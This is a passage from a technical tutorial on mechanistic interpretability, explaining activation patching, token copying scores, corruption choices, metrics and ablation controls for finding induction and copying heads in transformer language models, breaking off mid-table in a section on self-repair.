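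A head can also write the right token without affecting the prediction. Direct logit attribution multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix as if there were no layers in between. A later head or MLP layer could cancel the contribution by writing the opposite vector, and the head's copying score would be the same.

High scores are common, so a high score alone is weak evidence. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Models with higher top scores tended to gain more from context, but the relationship was not statistically significant (rank correlation 0.57, p = 0.139). Within a model, the scores help predict a head's causal effect, but far from perfectly. Feucht and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between next-token matching and the effect of patching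 in Llama-2-7b.

The screen can also miss important heads. A previous-token head may score near zero on both measures, even though the induction head depends on it to find a match. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used the weights of GPT-2 small to identify a group of 30 heads in which the induction heads were concentrated. Replacing the whole group's outputs with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's gain from repetition, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups matched for size and layer. Scoring heads one at a time would have missed some of this group, and a researcher who patches only the top scorers would never test them. It is better to patch every head when there is enough compute, and otherwise to use the scores to choose where to start.

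## Activation patching on a copy task, step by step

Activation patching on a copy task needs a clean prompt, where the model can copy the answer, and a corrupt prompt, where it can't. If replacing a head's output in the corrupt run with its output from the clean run makes the answer more likely, the clean output carried something that favours the answer.

### The procedure

In the running example, the clean prompt is "lamp seven grid oak verb lamp seven grid". It stops at the second "grid", so the next token should be "oak". A corrupt prompt could be "frog ten pipe milk jar lamp seven grid", which ends the same way but has nothing to copy. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The experiment has five steps.

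1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every head's output at the final "grid".
2. Run the model on the corrupt prompt and record the probability of "oak".
3. Run the corrupt prompt again, but at the final "grid" replace one head's output with the value from step 1. Record the new probability of "oak".
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the one in step 3. The difference is that head's effect on this pair of prompts.
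5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other head. Then repeat everything with new random tokens, and average each head's effects.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard design as the same three runs: clean, corrupt and patched.

During the patched run, the earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer produce the same outputs as in the corrupt run. Later layers take the changed residual stream as input, so their outputs may change too. The measured effect therefore includes both what the head adds directly to the logits and any effect its output has through later layers, while direct logit attribution measures only the direct contribution.

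The experimenter must also choose where in the head to make the replacement. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces the weighted average of the values, just before the output matrix. Since that matrix is the same in both runs, this has the same effect as replacing the head's final output. This method also works in models where several heads share one set of keys and values, whereas patching those shared vectors would change several heads at once.

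Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, so patching each head separately on 1,024 pairs of prompts takes over a million runs. But each run can take very little compute. A position in these models can affect only itself and later positions, so a patch at the last position leaves all the others unchanged. A researcher can keep the keys and values from the corrupt run and recompute only the last position, starting from the patched layer.

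### The token copying score

Feucht and colleagues turned this procedure into the token copying score. Their clean prompt has the same form as the one for next-token matching: random tokens $x_1 \ldots x_n$, a short random run $r_1 \ldots r_m$, a newline, and the first $n$ tokens again, written $x'_1 \ldots x'_n$. The correct next token is $r_1$. To make the corrupt prompt, they resample everything before the newline and leave the second copy unchanged.

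They patch at $x'_n$, the last token before the answer. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with output $a^{(l,h)}$, the score is

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left( P\!\left(r_1 \,\middle|\, a^{(l,h)}_{\text{clean}} \xrightarrow{\;x'_n\;} p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) - P\!\left(r_1 \,\middle|\, p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of random runs, and the arrow means the head's clean output replaces its output at $x'_n$ in the corrupt prompt. A score of 0.01 means the patch raises the probability of the correct token by one percentage point on average, and a negative score means the patch lowers that probability.

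Most scores are far smaller than 0.01. In the slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) explains the method with the sentence "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", in which the tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". In the slides' example values, one head raises the probability of "card" by 0.002%, another lowers it by 0.003%, and others have no effect. We should expect such small effects, because patching changes one head in a thousand while the rest of the model is still processing a prompt with no repetition. A high token copying score means that a head raises the answer's probability more than other heads do, not that it could make the model copy by itself.

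The stored output has to come from the matching clean prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses a very similar formula, but it patches in a head's average output over many clean prompts. In its antonym task, the clean prompts contain pairs such as "Hot → Cold", and the corrupt ones contain unrelated pairs such as "House → Cold". Averaging makes sense there because all the clean prompts share the same relation between words. Random-token prompts have a different answer each time, so averaging over them would mostly erase the information a copying head carries.

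### Where the method comes from

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which estimates a cause's indirect effect, the part that passes through an intermediate variable. Zhang and Nanda trace the idea to a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the original input but sets the intermediate variable "to the value it would have taken under a different input" (*PatchLens*, 2026). In a copy task, the input is the prompt, the intermediate variable is one head's output, and the outcome is the probability of the answer.

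In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions, a closely related method that swaps internal values between runs on different inputs. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings.

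The names now overlap a good deal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against using the term "causal tracing" because some people use it only for the version with noise and others use it for any patching of clean activations into a corrupt run.

### Three ways to corrupt the prompt

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. If a head writes the same thing in both, replacing one output with the other changes nothing, however important the head may be. The choice of corrupt prompt therefore determines which heads the experiment can find. The five-token example allows three obvious choices:

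| What changes | First copy in the corrupt prompt | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | lamp seven grid milk verb | An earlier "grid", now followed by "milk" |
| The matching token | lamp seven pipe oak verb | "oak", but no earlier "grid" |
| Everything | frog ten pipe milk jar | Neither |

Replacing the answer isolates what an induction head writes, because the match is the same in both runs. The head still finds the earlier "grid" and attends to position 4, but it now copies "milk".

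Replacing the matching token removes the match but leaves "oak" at position 4. The token before "oak" is now "pipe", so position 4 no longer fits the pattern an induction head attends to. The head's output contains "oak" in the clean run but not in the corrupt run, because only the clean run has a match.

Resampling the whole first copy, as Feucht and colleagues do, removes both. The choice of corruption matters for telling the induction head apart from other heads, even though an ideal induction head would show an effect under all three.

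When only the answer changes, the head that always attends four places back writes "oak" in the clean run and "milk" in the corrupt run, so patching makes it look like a copying head. The same happens when everything changes. When only the matching token changes, the head attends to "oak" and writes the same vector in both runs, so patching it has no effect. A head that slightly raises every token in the prompt would behave much the same. A high token copying score therefore doesn't prove that a head matches anything, but a second experiment that replaces only the matching token is an easy way to check.

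That corruption has a weakness too, because "lamp seven" still comes shortly before "oak" and some induction heads compare more than one preceding token. Such a head may still attend to "oak" in the corrupt run, and patching would then underestimate the head's contribution. One solution is to shuffle the first copy. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares repeated sequences of 60 random tokens with sequences whose second half is a random permutation of the first. For patching, it's better to permute the first half, so that both prompts end with the same tokens. A random permutation of five tokens leaves "oak" directly after "grid" one time in five, so the researcher should discard those cases.

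Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of corruption can matter. They patched heads in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", but almost every version of the experiment found all three when they corrupted the two names in the first clause.

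Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing tokens with adding noise to the embeddings. On clean sentences, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When noise was added, they gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21. When the names were swapped instead, they attended as they normally would, with the names' roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and they recommend replacing tokens whenever possible. Random-token tasks make this easy, because replacing the answer with a new random token produces another valid copy task with a different answer.

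### Why the final position misses previous-token heads

The two-head circuit needs a previous-token head to mark "oak" as the token that came after "grid". For two reasons, the token copying score almost certainly won't identify this head, even if it is essential to copying.

The first is that the patch goes in at position 8, but the previous-token head's useful output is the mark it writes at position 4. At position 8, the head writes information about the token at position 7, which is "seven" in both prompts, so the patch replaces its output with a nearly identical vector.

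Patching at position 4 would not be enough either, because Feucht and colleagues resample the whole first copy. In the example, position 4 now holds "milk". If we restore the previous-token head's clean output there, we mark "milk" as the token that came after "grid". The induction head then finds the match but copies "milk", so the patch does not make "oak" more likely.

For idealised versions of these heads, the expected results are as follows:

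| Corruption | Induction head, patched at position 8 | Head that counts four back, patched at position 8 | Previous-token head, patched at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Raises "oak" | Raises "oak" | No effect |
| The matching token | Raises "oak" | No effect | Raises "oak" |
| Everything | Raises "oak" | Raises "oak" | No effect |

Only the corruption that leaves "oak" in place and breaks the match can reveal the previous-token head by patching it alone.

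The induction head doesn't have this problem, because its clean output already contains the result of the earlier steps. In the clean run, the previous-token head marked "oak" and the induction head then attended to it. The patch copies the induction head's output into the corrupt run, where neither step took place. Clean-into-corrupt patching therefore tends to attribute the effect to the last component in a chain.

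Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer combines the two words and raises "Prize". If the corrupt prompt consists of random words, patching in clean activations one at a time identifies only the neuron. The neuron needs both the head's output and "Peace", so restoring only one of them doesn't raise "Prize".

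### Clean into corrupt, or corrupt into clean

We can also patch in the other direction, by running the clean prompt and replacing one head's output with its value from the corrupt run. A head matters in this experiment if the replacement makes the model perform worse. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call patching from clean into corrupt denoising. They stress that the two are not symmetric.

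Suppose two induction heads both write "oak", and either one is enough for the model to predict it. If we patch either head's clean output into the corrupt run, "oak" becomes likely, so we find both heads. If we instead remove one head's contribution from the clean run, the other still writes "oak" and the model still predicts it. Testing the heads one at a time this way could lead us to conclude that neither matters.

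Now suppose that a later component raises "oak" only if two heads have both written their part. Patching either head's clean output into the corrupt run does nothing, since the other part is still missing. Putting either head's corrupt output into the clean run breaks the prediction. The results are reversed:

| Relation between the two heads | Clean into corrupt | Corrupt into clean |
|---|---|---|
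| Redundant: either is enough | Finds both | Finds neither |
| Jointly necessary: both must work | Finds neither | Finds both |

The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" can mislead when applied to patching. People often say that patching clean into corrupt tests whether a head is sufficient, and that patching corrupt into clean tests whether it is necessary. But a head that raises the probability of the answer from 0.01% to 0.03% is not sufficient for copying in any ordinary sense. *HydraHead* (2026), which patches corrupt outputs into clean runs, describes a component with a negligible effect as dispensable. That is true of the component on its own, but if two redundant heads are both dispensable in this sense, removing both could still stop the model from copying.

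For a first search on a copy task, patching clean activations into the corrupt run is probably better. Models often contain many induction heads, and GPT-2-large could still copy without its five strongest. With that much redundancy, patching corrupt activations into the clean run could make nearly every copying head look unimportant. That direction is more useful for finding the earlier heads that supply the information used to find a match, as long as no other heads can substitute for them.

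Because clean-into-corrupt patching has low sensitivity, it is better to change as little of the prompt as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for checking a finished hypothesis. Resampling the whole first copy is a wide change, which makes it a demanding test, since the patched head has to affect the output without support from the rest of the prompt.

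### How the metric can reverse a ranking

After a patch, the researcher needs to measure how much the output changed. The token copying score uses the change in probability, which is easy to understand but can rank heads differently from other measures.

Suppose head A has a large proportional effect on a prompt where the answer started out very unlikely, and head B has a modest effect on another prompt where the answer was already fairly likely.

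| | Prompt 1, before → after | Prompt 2, before → after | Mean change in probability | Mean change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.0001 → 0.0101 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.005 | 2.31 |
| Head B | 0.0001 → 0.0001 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

Head B is five times as important as head A when measured by probability, but head A is more than ten times as important as head B when measured by log-probability (using natural logarithms). Both calculations are correct and use the same four patched runs.

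This is because heads add to logits, which softmax converts to probabilities very unevenly. If each patch changed only the logit of the answer, head A raised it by about 4.6 on the first prompt and head B raised it by about 0.46 on the second. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can increase the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probability is the better measure of how strongly a head writes the answer. Probability is more relevant to how often the model would produce the answer, although at these levels it rarely would.

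This affects the token copying score more than it affects most patching experiments, because the score's corrupt prompts contain nothing to copy. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a uniform guess gives each token a probability of about 0.00003. A head that adds 2 to the logit of one of those tokens raises its probability to only about 0.0002. If the answer is a comma that starts at 0.02, the same addition raises its probability to about 0.13. Feucht and colleagues shuffle real documents, which contain many common tokens like commas, so a minority of prompts with common answers could contribute most of a head's score. Another metric might still rank the heads the same way, but that would be worth checking.

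A probability metric can also miss heads that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the right name less likely in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a negative head had to lower the probability by more than about 0.027. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupt run, so a head had to push it almost to zero to be detected. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, and the metric missed it. When they replaced all the names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and the metric missed both heads, while a metric based on logits still found them. The token copying score must have the same problem with the anti-copying heads that Olsson and colleagues found.

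Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. They rescale it so that 0 corresponds to the corrupt run and 1 to the clean run:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If the clean run gives a difference of 6 between "oak" and "milk", the corrupt run gives −6, and the patched run gives −3, the effect is 0.25. A head that raises both tokens equally has an effect of 0, which is usually what we want.

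This metric suits the corruption that replaces only the answer, since "milk" is the obvious wrong token. Probability works badly there because, if the model is nearly certain of "milk" in the corrupt run, a patch can raise the logit of "oak" considerably but barely change its probability. Resampling everything leaves no obvious wrong answer, so the researcher has to choose one or compare the logit of "oak" with the average logit of a set of unrelated tokens.

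The logit difference can also rise because a patch damages the model. The model strongly favours the wrong answer, "milk", in the corrupt run, so a damaging patch may lower that logit and leave the logit for "oak" unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest looking at the two logits separately. They also advise against relying on accuracy or rank when searching for heads, because most heads contribute a little and few push the answer over a threshold on their own.

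They generally advise computing several metrics, since running the model takes most of the compute. For the token copying score, also recording the log-probability would take almost no extra work and would show whether a few prompts dominate the average.

### Where the token copying heads are

Feucht and colleagues computed the score for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. These open models are similar in size, but their training ranged from 0.3 trillion tokens for Pythia to more than 15 trillion for Llama 3. Each has 1,024 heads in 32 layers.

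The 16 highest-scoring heads in each model are scattered through the layers, with more in the later ones. For example, the third-highest scorer in Llama-2-7b is in layer 11, and three of the top four in OLMo-2-7b are in layers 9, 18 and 21. The heads that score highest on the concept copying score, which measures a head's effect on the second token of a longer word, are mostly in the early-middle layers.

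The late layers are slightly surprising, since Olsson and colleagues found most induction heads in the first half of the layers in their larger models. But they studied different models and identified the heads differently. The patching method may also favour late heads. After a late head writes "oak", few layers remain that could cancel it, while an early head's output must pass through many layers that are otherwise processing a prompt without repetition. Measuring how much of each head's effect reaches the logits directly would help test this explanation.

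In Llama-2-7b, the patching score has a correlation of 0.63 with next-token matching, so a linear relationship with attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in patching scores (0.63² ≈ 0.40). The rest could reflect differences in what heads write, how later layers respond, the unevenness of the probability metric, or noise.

Feucht and colleagues found significant correlations in the other three models too, though they describe the scatterplots as "quite noisy". With 1,024 heads, even a correlation of 0.1 would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.001. Still, it's reasonable to conclude that heads that attend to the right token are more likely to promote it.

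### Attribution patching for large models

Patching every head at every position takes a lot of compute. With 1,024 heads and a 50-token prompt, there are 51,200 patches for each pair of prompts. The shortcut of recomputing only the last position no longer helps with most of them. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once.

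The gradient of the metric with respect to a head's output gives the change in the metric for a very small change in that output. Attribution patching assumes that the same rate holds all the way from the corrupt value to the clean one. For a metric $m$ and a head output $a$, the estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx \left(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}}\right) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupt}}$$

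The method needs one forward run on each prompt and a backward pass through the corrupt run, which computes the gradients for every head and position together. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward runs, so the total is equivalent to about four forward runs instead of 51,200.

The estimate is accurate when the metric changes almost linearly with the patch, so the choice of metric matters even more than in exact patching. Suppose again that head A's only effect on the first prompt was to raise the answer's logit by 4.6. At a starting probability of 0.0001, the gradient of probability is tiny, so the estimated increase is about 0.0005, while the real increase was 0.01, about twenty times as much. For head B on the second prompt, the estimate is 0.042 and the real increase was 0.05. Gradients of probability would therefore make head A look even weaker relative to head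 B than the exact increases in probability do. With log-probability, the estimates are 4.6 for head A and 0.42 for head B, and the exact values are 4.6 and 0.41.

Using log-probability doesn't remove all the error. For example, patching a previous-token head at position 4 changes where a later induction head attends, and that head's attention scores go through another softmax. A small change in the mark might hardly move the attention, while the full change moves nearly all of it to "oak". The gradient at the corrupt run would then predict little effect for a head that the circuit depends on. The gradient is likely to be more accurate for heads that write the answer at the last position, since much of their effect may go straight to the logits.

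*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the estimates to pick the most promising components, then patching those exactly. This removes heads that the approximation overrated, but it can't recover those wrongly placed near zero. Patching a random sample of the low scorers as well would help estimate how many were missed. If the search is limited to the last position, patching every head exactly may take little enough compute to make the approximation unnecessary.

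## Controls that a patching or ablation result needs

A large effect in a patching or ablation experiment doesn't always come from the head being tested. The code may change the wrong numbers, the intervention may damage the model generally, or other components may hide most of the loss. Huang works through several of these problems in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Each prompt has four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word is the fourth.

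### Removing the right numbers

Researchers usually ablate or patch a head with a hook, a small function that reads or changes the values passing through one part of the network. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers at every position. The model joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix:

$$\text{output} = W_O \begin{bmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

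Here $z_h$ is head $h$'s weighted average of values, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of 64 columns that multiplies it. The output also has 768 numbers, but they can no longer be separated by head because each is a sum over all 12 heads.

Suppose only two heads exist, producing the numbers 3 and 1, and the output matrix turns these into (3 + 2 × 1, 4 × 3 + 1), or (5, 13). Removing the first head should leave (2, 1). If we instead set the first output number to zero, we get (0, 13), which keeps most of the first head's contribution and deletes part of the second's.

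Huang found this mistake in an existing ablation program. Its results barely correlated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. The correlation was also near zero in DistilGPT2, a smaller model (r = 0.001). The mistake is easy to miss because the list has the same length before and after the multiplication, so the code runs normally and produces plausible numbers.

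The hook belongs on the input to the output matrix, where each head still has its own 64 numbers. Huang's code automatically checks that the hook zeroes only the chosen head's numbers there and that removing the hook restores the original output. An equally simple test for patching is to patch a head's clean output into the same clean run, which should change nothing.

### When accuracy has no room to move

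GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right. Its average log-probability for the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. That is usually enough to rank first among 50,000 tokens, so removing a head could lower the probability considerably without changing the answer.

Ablating one of the five heads that Huang selected lowered the correct token's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. (A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms.) A drop of that size would reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%, which might still be the highest in the vocabulary, so accuracy might not change.

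Accuracy has the opposite problem when a model can hardly do the task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports how often three models ranked the right token first on a synthetic copy task, before and after ablating eight or nine previous-token heads:

| Model | Before | After ablating previous-token heads | After ablating matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
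| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

No ablation could have lowered OLMo's accuracy by more than one percentage point, and ablating random heads raised it by more than that. In OLMoE, ablating random heads lowered accuracy by more than half as much as ablating the previous-token heads did. The Pythia result is more convincing, but all three models were so bad at the task that log-probability would have been a much better measure than accuracy.

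### Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another

If a researcher measures 144 heads and reports the five largest effects, those numbers will probably be too high. Each measurement includes some noise, and picking the largest favours heads whose noise was positive. Huang avoided this by choosing the five heads on 100 prompts and measuring their effects on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was very similar on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so noise had little effect here. It could matter more in a model with 1,024 heads or an experiment with fewer prompts.

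Testing on new prompts is easy with random-token tasks, because a program can generate as many as the researcher wants. But new prompts from the same generator guard only against results that arose by chance. If the copies are always the same distance apart, a head that attends a fixed number of positions back will pass on both the original and the new prompts. The test prompts should therefore use different gaps and lengths as well as different tokens.

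Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, use a stricter protocol that fixes the set of heads before measuring their effect. They studied early training checkpoints of Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary. At these checkpoints the models prefer "John", the repeated name, to the correct "Mary", and the researchers wanted to find the heads responsible. Their protocol has four steps, each with its own prompts:

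1. Replace each head's output in turn, and keep the heads whose replacement makes the model favour the correct name more.
2. Rank these heads on a second set of prompts, then freeze the list. No later result can add or remove a head.
3. Calculate each frozen head's average output on prompts where no name repeats.
4. On a final set of prompts, replace the frozen heads' outputs with those averages and measure the effect.

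The prompts in the last two steps share no names or sentence templates. In the official 160-million-parameter model, replacing the 21 frozen heads raised the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one by 0.80. The increase was 0.29 at 410 million parameters and 0.38 at 1 billion. All the confidence intervals were above zero, but they may be less reliable than they look because they rest on only three sentence templates.

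The protocol would be easy to adapt to random tokens. The prompts for the third step would be random sequences whose second half doesn't repeat the first.

### What to compare the heads with

Removing almost any head may do some damage, so an effect means little without a comparison. Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer:

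| Heads | Mean effect per head on new prompts (nats) | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Matched by layer | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. Matching the controls by layer was important because three of the five selected heads were in layer 0, whose output every later layer uses. These controls needed no extra runs, since Huang had already measured every head separately. But this method gives the average effect of five separate ablations, so a researcher who ablates a whole group at once needs to ablate each control group together too.

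A small control group limits how low a test's p-value can go. *Reading Without a Reader* compared each top induction head with 24 random heads, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/25, or 0.04. Three of the eight models reached that value, which shows only that no random head did more damage than the induction head.

Bajaj and colleagues excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores when choosing random control heads. This keeps other copying heads out of the comparison, but the controls can then come from different depths in the model than the heads being tested. Drawing controls from the same layers would separate the effect of copying from the effect of depth.

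Dahiya and Blondin matched their controls even more closely. They drew 200 control sets from the same layers as the selected heads and matched them on features including attention to each name, output length and direct effect on the logits. In the official 160-million-parameter model, replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing the control sets changed it by between −0.02 and 0.06. In a separately trained model of the same size, the selected heads' effect was 0.319 and the best control set's was 0.316. Random controls might not have revealed how small this second difference was.

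### Comparing a head with an MLP layer

*Reading Without a Reader* (July 2026) also ablated the MLP in the same layer as each top induction head. The table gives the drop in a copying score after each ablation. The last column gives the number of standard deviations between the head's effect and the average for the 24 random heads.

| Model | Top induction head | MLP in the same layer | Head compared with random heads |
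|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.097 | 0.258 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | −0.056 | 0.123 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.466 | 0.144 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.413 | 2.158 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.652 | 0.650 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.094 | −0.270 | 2.1 |

Removing the MLP did more damage in five of the eight models. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can't copy "oak" from earlier in the prompt. It may prepare information that the copying heads use, or removing it may just disrupt later layers. A component can therefore be important to a copying task without doing any copying.

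Comparing one head with a whole MLP layer is somewhat biased against the head, because an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has about 24 times as many weights. The comparison is still a useful check on the claim that copying depends mainly on attention heads. The paper concludes only that induction circuits are causally involved in copying.

The table also shows why raw effects can be misleading. The top head's effect was almost as large in Pythia-70M as in Pythia-160M, but in the smaller model it was less than one standard deviation above the average for random heads. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so losing any one of them may do considerable damage.

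### Heads that matter for other tasks too

A head that clearly beats its controls may still be useful for much more than copying. Huang tested this by ablating the same five heads on simple addition problems. On average, the ablation hurt copying by only 0.139 nats more than it hurt addition, so it must have hurt addition by about 0.27 nats. About 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large (p = 0.078), so this was only weak evidence that the effect was specific to copying.

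Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The heads still had a larger effect on copying than their controls did, but there was no good evidence that this effect was specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

This doesn't prove that the heads in GPT-2 small are general-purpose. The model got every addition problem wrong, so it isn't clear what a change in log-probability on that task means. A better control would be a task the model can do without copying, such as predicting ordinary text with no repeated phrases.

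The five heads are 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0, written as layer.head. Their locations are also surprising, because earlier research on GPT-2 small identified induction heads in the middle layers, such as 5.5 and 6.9, and none of those made the top five. Huang doesn't claim that the selected heads perform induction. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

The simplest is that zeroing an early head disrupts everything after it. The failed specificity test fits this explanation.

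Some of the early heads might instead supply information that the induction heads need to find a match. The drop in Pythia 1B after ablating previous-token heads shows that this dependence can be strong.

The middle heads may also compensate for one another when one is removed. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing GPT-2 small's top induction head slightly improved the copying score. A ranking based on single ablations could easily put such a head near the bottom.

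Finally, a model might solve the task without induction. The fourth word is the only one that hasn't appeared twice, so a model could find it by favouring words from the prompt and suppressing those already repeated. The word is also always four positions back, so a head that attends by position could also find it.

Longer sequences with varying gaps would test the last explanation. Patching the clean outputs of heads 5.5 and 6.9 into a corrupt run would test whether redundancy is hiding their effect, since this can reveal a head's effect even when other heads do the same job.

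### Zero, mean or another prompt's output

Huang used only zero ablation and notes that setting a head's output to exactly zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt. The vector carries no information about which token to copy, but later layers were trained with it in the residual stream. Removing it could hurt copying and lead us to conclude wrongly that the head copies. Removing a vector with a large norm also changes the norm of the residual stream, so layer normalisation rescales everything else in the stream by a different factor.

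Each of the usual replacements can mislead in a different way:

| Replacement | What it keeps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the head | Removes constant output that later layers rely on |
| Mean over many prompts | The constant part of the output | May be a vector that no real prompt produces |
| Output from another prompt | A realistic output | May push the model towards the other prompt's answer |

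Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these replacements can differ in strength and even in direction. They took pairs of true and false statements and found neurons whose values helped the model tell the two apart. For a neuron with value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they place any replacement value $v$ on a common scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

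The original value gives $\lambda = 1$ and the partner's value gives −1. The midpoint gives 0, where the neuron favours neither answer.

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -4$, so zero ablation reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong as on the false statement. If the neuron's mean over the whole dataset is 4.5, mean ablation gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and only halves the signal. For another pair with values of 4.1 and 3.9, the same mean gives $\lambda = 5$ and strengthens the signal fivefold.

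The scale doesn't apply directly to random-token copying, where a head outputs a vector and there are thousands of possible answers. But the same problem could arise in any direction that separates two tokens, such as "oak" and "milk".

Taking the output from another prompt avoids artificial values, but if that prompt is also a copy task, the head's output may promote its answer, "milk". The probability of "oak" could then fall because the experimenter added a wrong answer, on top of any loss from removing the right one. Dahiya and Blondin used averages over prompts without repeated names to avoid this.

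Researchers also use these terms differently. Bajaj and colleagues describe "mean ablation" as setting a head's attention scores to their mean value. If every position gets the same score, the head attends evenly to the whole prompt and still writes information about its tokens, so this is a much weaker intervention than replacing the head's output with an average over many prompts.

For random-token tasks, the best default is probably to replace a head's output with its mean over sequences that don't repeat, and to check the result against replacements taken from several individual sequences of the same kind. If a head matters only under zero ablation, a likely explanation is that setting its output to zero disrupted the rest of the model.

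Patching clean outputs into a corrupt run needs a similar check, because it combines activations that do not normally occur together. A researcher can patch in the same head's output from a different clean prompt, where the answer is "milk". If the head carries the copied token, this should raise "milk" and not "oak".

Dahiya and Blondin ran a closely related test by changing only the values that their selected heads retrieved from the first mention of the repeated name. In the official 160-million-parameter model, the original name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.26. This is much better evidence of copying than a drop in performance after ablation, because general damage would be unlikely to raise the logit of the substituted name in particular.

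### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. When researchers remove a head, later components often change their outputs and offset part of the effect, which is called self-repair. This differs from ordinary redundancy, where other heads already write the answer before the ablation and continue to do so afterward.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide some of the strongest recent evidence. They ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, then compared two quantities. The deficit $D$ is the amount those heads directly contributed to the logit difference between the two names. The harm $H$ is the amount by which that difference actually fell. Self-repair accounts for the gap:

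$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$R$ comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name. These heads respond to the retrieval heads' output, so they suppress the name less without it. $B$ is the combined change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ comes from the final layer normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, including 0.32 from weaker suppression ($R$) and 0.51 from the other heads and MLP layers ($B$).

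The researchers then removed a similar direct contribution from six Pythia models. They also repeated the ablation while holding the suppressing heads and the main responding heads at their original outputs at the answer position:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Harm at the output | Harm with these heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
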